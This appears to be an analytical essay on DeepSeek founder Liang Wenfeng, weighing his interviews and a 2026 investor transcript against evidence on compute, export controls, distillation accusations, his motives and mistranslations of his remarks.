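- DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series cards. Most had arrived in the previous month or two, and many more were on order, nearly all from Nvidia.
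- Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang thought the big internet companies were getting well over 100,000 each.
- Four Ascend 950s could do the work of one Nvidia GB300, and Huawei was about two years behind. DeepSeek's 16,000 would therefore match only about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer cards.
- Training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s, before counting any research.

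This contradicts the 2024 interview, in which Liang said that China definitely didn't lack capital for innovation, but didn't know how to organise its talent. He now gave lower investment as one of the two causes of China's compute shortage. According to the transcript, he also saw almost no gap in people, and thought that any difference in their ability came from having less compute to experiment with.

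He also contradicts himself within the transcript, telling the investors that DeepSeek lacked neither money nor resources, but he was talking then about whether DeepSeek would reach AGI at all. He thought it would as long as the team stayed together, and that other shortages would only delay it.

Liang had an obvious reason to talk about chips, since he was speaking to people whose money he wanted to spend on them. But the change is still worth taking seriously, because DeepSeek had been doing original research for two years and, by his estimate, was still one to two years behind. If imitation had been the real cause of the gap, original research should have closed more of it.

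Without that research, DeepSeek would probably have been further behind. Liang said DeepSeek did the same things as the American labs one to two years later, with a twentieth of the compute. A lab that arrives later needs less compute anyway, because methods have improved and it knows which approaches work, so DeepSeek's own methods don't account for the whole difference.

Outside evidence supports the view that Chinese labs are short of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

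DeepSeek's own chip holdings are harder to establish. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, but that is only the minimum it must have had. In late 2024 ChinaTalk quoted a guess by Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to "upwards of 50k Hopper GPUs" (Nvidia's H series). That is two and a half times the figure in the transcript from about a year and a half earlier.

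Part of the difference may come from how people count. The H series includes the H20, a much weaker card that Nvidia made for China, and 50,000 H20s would equal far fewer H100s. Patel's guess also included High-Flyer's machines. But if most of the 20,000 had just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 at the start of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his guess.

According to the transcript, Liang also said that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek "can buy some noncompliant cards" (可以买一些不合规的卡). He didn't say which rules he meant. The obvious reading is American export controls, but Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips. He also didn't say that DeepSeek had already bought such cards. Before the questions began, the host asked the investors not to repeat sensitive details, including the number of cards.

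Liang said that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help Huawei improve the software around them. He had complained in 2024 that Chinese chips lacked a technical community, and DeepSeek was now helping to provide one. It was using TileLang, a programming language that lets it write chip-level code without relying on Nvidia's software, though the code runs 1 or 2 percent slower. Liang predicted that within a year everyone would see that the software for Chinese chips was good enough, but that production would remain the bottleneck for perhaps three years.

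The record so far is mixed. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R1's successor on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek has since published the code it uses to run finished models on Huawei's chips. Training is harder, and it is not yet clear whether the prediction will hold there.

### Has DeepSeek stopped following?

OpenAI had released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, four months before R1. Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, wrote that R1 showed only that Liang could make a model about as good as OpenAI's latest. It also repeated the common suspicion that DeepSeek's low costs came from chips High-Flyer had bought cheaply rather than from better algorithms. The figures for MLA count against this, since the memory a model needs per token doesn't depend on chip prices.

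Xinmin Weekly was right that R1 had the same goal as o1. But OpenAI hadn't published its method, so DeepSeek had to find one. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model tried problems and received rewards for correct answers, without first being trained on worked examples. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, GRPO. The usual method needs a second model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO instead compares the scores of several answers the model writes to the same question, which saves a lot of memory.

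DeepSeek's later work has followed the same pattern. *DeepSeek's Technical Playbook*, a survey of its papers, finds that it repeatedly identifies where a model wastes compute or memory and designs an alternative that uses less while keeping the quality. *DeepSeek V4* describes two more examples, a new form of compressed attention for long texts and a change to the connections between layers that makes training more stable. DeepSeek has also borrowed ideas; Zhao and colleagues say earlier work elsewhere inspired V3's method for predicting several tokens at once.

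DeepSeek's original work has mainly been in finding cheaper ways to build and run models, while American labs have usually been first to demonstrate new capabilities. American companies were ahead of DeepSeek on both reasoning and agents, which are part of Liang's own roadmap.

American AI companies have accused DeepSeek of imitation in a more literal sense. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained a model on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek replied when Nature published the R1 paper that September. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3, the model R1 was built on, had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by those models. In February 2026 Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts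 to collect more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models.

DeepSeek's reply addresses deliberate copying of OpenAI's reasoning but doesn't rule out indirect copying, and outsiders can't check for either kind because DeepSeek doesn't publish its training data. If the accusations are true, some of the ability of DeepSeek's models came from American models. But distillation can't explain MLA or GRPO, because a model's answers don't reveal how to design such methods. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, which made that reasoning difficult to copy.

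Continual learning would be a better test of whether DeepSeek can lead. According to the transcript, Liang said that looking for a method for it took ideas and very few chips, and he compared the search to a lottery that anyone could enter. If he is right, a shortage of chips shouldn't stop DeepSeek from finding one first.

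## How did commentators outside China read the interviews after R1?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. Journalists and policy analysts wanted to know what Liang wanted to achieve, but he gave no new interviews, and DeepSeek didn't respond when Reuters asked for one. So they turned to his 2023 and 2024 interviews with Waves, and many read more into them than he had said.

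### Do export controls work?

American supporters of export controls repeatedly quoted one remark from the 2024 interview. When Yu asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, Liang said that money had never been the problem and, in ChinaTalk's translation, that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) took this as a clear sign that the controls were DeepSeek's main bottleneck, and added that the bottleneck was tightening. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) cited the remark to argue for stricter rules, and Tech Policy Press cited it in support of keeping controls as a tool against China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* went further, saying that Liang had called the controls the greatest challenge for both DeepSeek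 and "the wider Chinese AI ecosystem".

The remark is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted chips it couldn't buy. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that Liang had reportedly made the same complaint to China's premier, Li Qiang, at a meeting on the day R1 came out. But Liang was talking about one company in July 2024, so the remark can't show that the bottleneck was still tightening six months later. He thought Chinese AI as a whole mainly lacked confidence and good organisation, and he didn't say that chips were its greatest problem.

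CSIS also misread Liang's estimate that Chinese developers needed two to four times as much compute for the same result. It attributed the difference to American chip restrictions, specifically to using Nvidia's H800 instead of the H100. Liang had attributed it to less efficient models and training, which DeepSeek's researchers could work on themselves, and he didn't mention chips.

Xu predicted that DeepSeek would need a great deal of money quickly if Nvidia's products became easier to get. Money may not have been a problem in 2024 partly because the chip ban left the company so little to spend it on.

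Other commentators thought R1 showed that the controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, called China's gains in efficiency a direct response to the restrictions. Alec Muffett, in *DeepSeek FAQ*, recommended an essay of the same name by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, and particularly liked its observation that DeepSeek had succeeded because of the controls.

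Liang's remarks also support this side a little. He said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new model designs because it wanted more capability from limited resources. But he didn't say that the controls limited those resources, and by his account MLA began with a young researcher's interest in how attention designs had changed. CSIS points out that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed.

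Critics and supporters of the export controls could both use DeepSeek as evidence. The controls were supposed to prevent a Chinese model close to the best American ones, so critics could treat R1 as a sign that they had failed. Supporters compared R1 with what DeepSeek might have built with more chips, and on that comparison the controls can look like a success. Liang's remark is relevant only to the supporters' comparison.

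R1 was also a poor test of the controls as they stood in 2025. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model, V3, on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls and could legally sell in China until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. Liang was complaining about chips he could no longer get. RAND thought that if the controls had worked from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's computing performance. CSIS even took Thompson's observation that DeepSeek's methods suited chips with slow connections between them as strong evidence that it really had used H800s.

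Supporters of export controls disagreed about how short of chips DeepSeek was. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cited a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He concluded that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than they were, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. He still supported controls because he expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, which he thought would be much harder to smuggle than tens of thousands.

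Amodei never quotes Liang's remark about chips, which would have been awkward for him, because the ban could hardly have been DeepSeek's main problem if it had nearly as many chips as its American rivals. He mentions DeepSeek's interviews only to say that its people seem like "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology", and then adds that they are beholden to an authoritarian government. He was willing to believe that their motives were good, but didn't think this was a reason to sell them chips.

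### Idealism or strategy?

Some readers took Liang for an idealist. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: A Tragedy Foretold?* reported that in 2023 he had very clearly said there was no commercial rationale for DeepSeek's dream of "limitless research". He is less definite in Cosmia Nebula's translation, where he tells Yu that he probably can't find a commercial reason, and Yu is the one who brings up research with unlimited investment. He had also just told her that DeepSeek could publish most of its results and still make money.

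Xu thought Liang's openness came from the culture of Chinese programmers, who use the phrase 开源情怀 for a sense of calling about open source. Many engineers of Liang's generation had learned from Western open-source software, and later wanted to make software that Western companies would use. Xu said they would answer questions and fix bugs for these users in the middle of the night, for free, because they cared more about recognition than money. This fits what Liang said in 2024 about researchers being proud when others follow their work. But Xu was describing a community he knew, and only thought it likely that Liang felt the same way.

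*China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, published in Xu's own newsletter, Interconnected, also offers a less idealistic explanation. It describes open source as a proven way to catch up with a market leader and erode its advantage, and says this was why Meta published Llama. Openness also helps a company hire academics who want to keep sharing their ideas. Liang had himself made the point about hiring, but he never told Waves that he wanted to weaken OpenAI, only that staying closed wouldn't protect it for long.

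By August 2026 ChinaTalk had the transcript of the investor meeting and focused more on DeepSeek's business. According to the transcript, Liang said most of DeepSeek's revenue came from business customers, and gave a hypothetical figure for the year in the hundreds of millions of dollars. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs an open model on its own machines, so ChinaTalk reasoned that these customers must be paying for the API. It also thought Liang expected China to become the world's "token factory", pushing down the price of AI as it had for manufactured goods.

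Yet the transcript also contains some of his most idealistic language. In the Chinese text on Gelonghui, he began by telling the investors that DeepSeek's first few dozen people hadn't thought about making money or going public. He said they had started out of great goodwill towards the world and believed the work was useful to humanity. He then conceded that other temptations had appeared once there was a lot of money to be made.

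ChinaTalk saw no contradiction between mission and business, because Liang argued that a worthy mission makes a company more successful commercially. This seems right, but it is hard to tell how much weight he gives each motive. In 2024 he talked about pride and culture to a public that included researchers he wanted to hire, while in 2026 he talked about margins to investors. The difference could easily come from the audience rather than a change of mind.

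### Was he doing it for China?

The Reuters profile, which Business Recorder carried in full, described Liang as the face of China's technology industry and of its hope of overcoming export controls. It quoted his remark that China's AI can't stay in the position of following forever, a central point of the 2024 interview. But other people had placed the hope of beating the controls in him. Reuters thought his invitation to speak at Li Qiang's meeting showed that Beijing recognised DeepSeek's importance, though this is better evidence of the government's plans than of his.

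Wanning Sun, a professor of media in Sydney, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (2025). She wrote that people who listened to Liang's interviews were unlikely to think he wanted to be "the poster child for China's nation-building project". She thought he was challenging the leaders of China's own AI industry to change their habits or make way for younger people. This captures the tone well, since Liang criticises Chinese companies far more than American ones. But she plays down how often he talks about China as a whole. He said that China should contribute more and needed people at the frontier.

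A third version came from The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), a translation of the 2024 interview that the left-wing site MR Online republished. Its introduction credits "China" with building one of the world's best models for $6 million and calls R1 part of an "Eastern-led revolution". In the translation itself, however, Liang credits decades of progress to "Western-led technology communities". He wants China to join that work and doesn't talk about taking it over. He also says that V2 would be quite ordinary among the innovations that appear every day in the United States.

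Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, thought Liang was full of enthusiasm for open source in 2023 but more interested in 2024 in showing that Chinese engineers could do "hardcore innovation". This is partly right, but Yu's questions had changed too. In 2023 she mostly wanted to know why a hedge fund was building language models. In 2024 she suggested to Liang that Americans are good at innovation and the Chinese at applications, so it is not surprising that he talked about China. Schneider also summarised the 2023 message as "good for humanity", but Liang said then only that he wanted more people to be able to use the technology cheaply. Schneider's summary is closer to what Liang reportedly told investors in 2026.

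Xu thought the two motives could coexist. He called the wish to see Western companies use Chinese software "somewhat nationalistic", but also a matter of engineering pride. He doubted the theory that DeepSeek had released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration to make a political point. It had released V3 the day after Christmas, about the worst time to get attention in the West, and Xu thought the company was trying to finish its work before the Chinese New Year.

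By 2026 there was more support for reading the interviews in national terms. ChinaTalk thought Liang had "somewhat settled into the national-champion role", and noted that he used phrases like "historic mission" when he told investors how China would overcome its lack of chips. But it also thought he was reluctant to be part of "China, Inc." He reportedly told the investors that the government wouldn't give DeepSeek a cent if it failed. ChinaTalk doubted that this was literally true and suspected he was assuring them that he would be careful with their money.

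### AGI and safety

Liang doesn't discuss the dangers of AI in either interview. In late 2024 ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement also didn't mention safety, only "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". In 2026 ChinaTalk wrote that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting, and that Liang seemed to think AGI was worth pursuing for its own sake.

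Yu never asked Liang about risk, so Liang's silence on it is weak evidence. But he talked at length about why he wanted to build AGI, and someone who had founded a company mainly because he was worried about AGI would probably have said so. It is reasonable to conclude that danger was not one of his main reasons for starting DeepSeek. His silence doesn't show that he thinks AGI is safe or that DeepSeek does no work on safety, and the risk policy the company published in December 2026 covers loss of control.

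The behaviour of DeepSeek's models is better evidence about safety than Liang's opinions are. When Amodei discussed safety with ChinaTalk in February 2025, he was concerned that DeepSeek's model would generate information about bioweapons when asked. People can test that without knowing what Liang thinks.

The interviews are also weak evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The Foundation for American Innovation warned of "China's big push to AGI", but it based this on a state plan to invest a trillion yuan in data centres and cited Liang only for his remark about chips. The mission statement that omitted safety did not mention competition either. Schneider called Liang "the most AGI-pilled of all the Chinese AI lab leaders", meaning the one who believed in AGI most. If so, his views are a poor guide to what the others wanted. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had said in 2023 that China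 would never recreate OpenAI's success and that its companies should concentrate on applications. Xu thought most people should hesitate before inferring any larger pattern from DeepSeek.

In 2026 ChinaTalk wrote that Liang didn't sound like someone racing against time, since he thought machine intelligence still had a very long way to go. It added that a company that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over.

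### Lost in translation

All these readings depend on two interviews by one sympathetic journalist. In her introduction to the second, Yu calls Liang a technological idealist who puts right and wrong before profit and loss, and quotes unnamed people in the industry on his "terrifying ability to learn". She pressed him on how DeepSeek would make money and keep its lead, but didn't ask about censorship or his relations with the government. Xu also noticed that every interview Liang gave had a recruiting element. DeepSeek was competing for researchers with much larger companies, so Liang had a reason to emphasise things that appeal to good researchers, such as hard problems and freedom to explore, even if what he said about them was true.

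Most commentators outside China also read him in English, and the translations of the 2024 interview differ in ways that affect the argument.

| Passage | ChinaTalk | The China Academy | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "The Ultimate Tale of Chinese Tech Idealism" | "We're done following" | "The Story of a More Extreme Chinese Techno-Idealism" (Cosmia Nebula) |
| Chinese companies' habit of making money from other people's inventions | "this isn't inevitable" | "this isn't sustainable" | "that doesn't have to be the case" (Sun) |
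| What a company gains by publishing its work | "a cultural attraction" | "it attracts talent" | "soft power" (Reuters) |

The China Academy's title puts "We're done following" in quotation marks, but Liang doesn't say it anywhere in the interview. The word "sustainable" turns a remark about habit into a prediction that the old business model will fail, and Fortune (2025) quoted that version on the day Nvidia's shares fell. The last row matters most for the dispute about his motives. "Soft power" usually refers to a country's influence abroad, so a reader of the Reuters profile could think Liang was talking about foreign policy when he was explaining why people might like his company.

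Selective quotation also caused misunderstandings. CSIS quotes Liang as saying that High-Flyer wanted as much computing power as possible and was looking for a way to describe the whole financial market. These sentences come from two different answers, and CSIS omits his remark between them that purely quantitative investing needs only a few cards. Without that remark, he seems to have bought the chips for trading. CSIS also attributes a second quotation to "another 2023 interview", although both quotations appear to come from the same one.

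Sun made a similar mistake when she dated both interviews to 2023. This put Liang's remarks about Chinese originality a year too early, before he had V2 as an example. She also wrote that none of his team had studied overseas and that he was confident it included many of China's top 50 AI researchers. Liang had said only that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad, and Yu's question had referred to the top 50 in the world.
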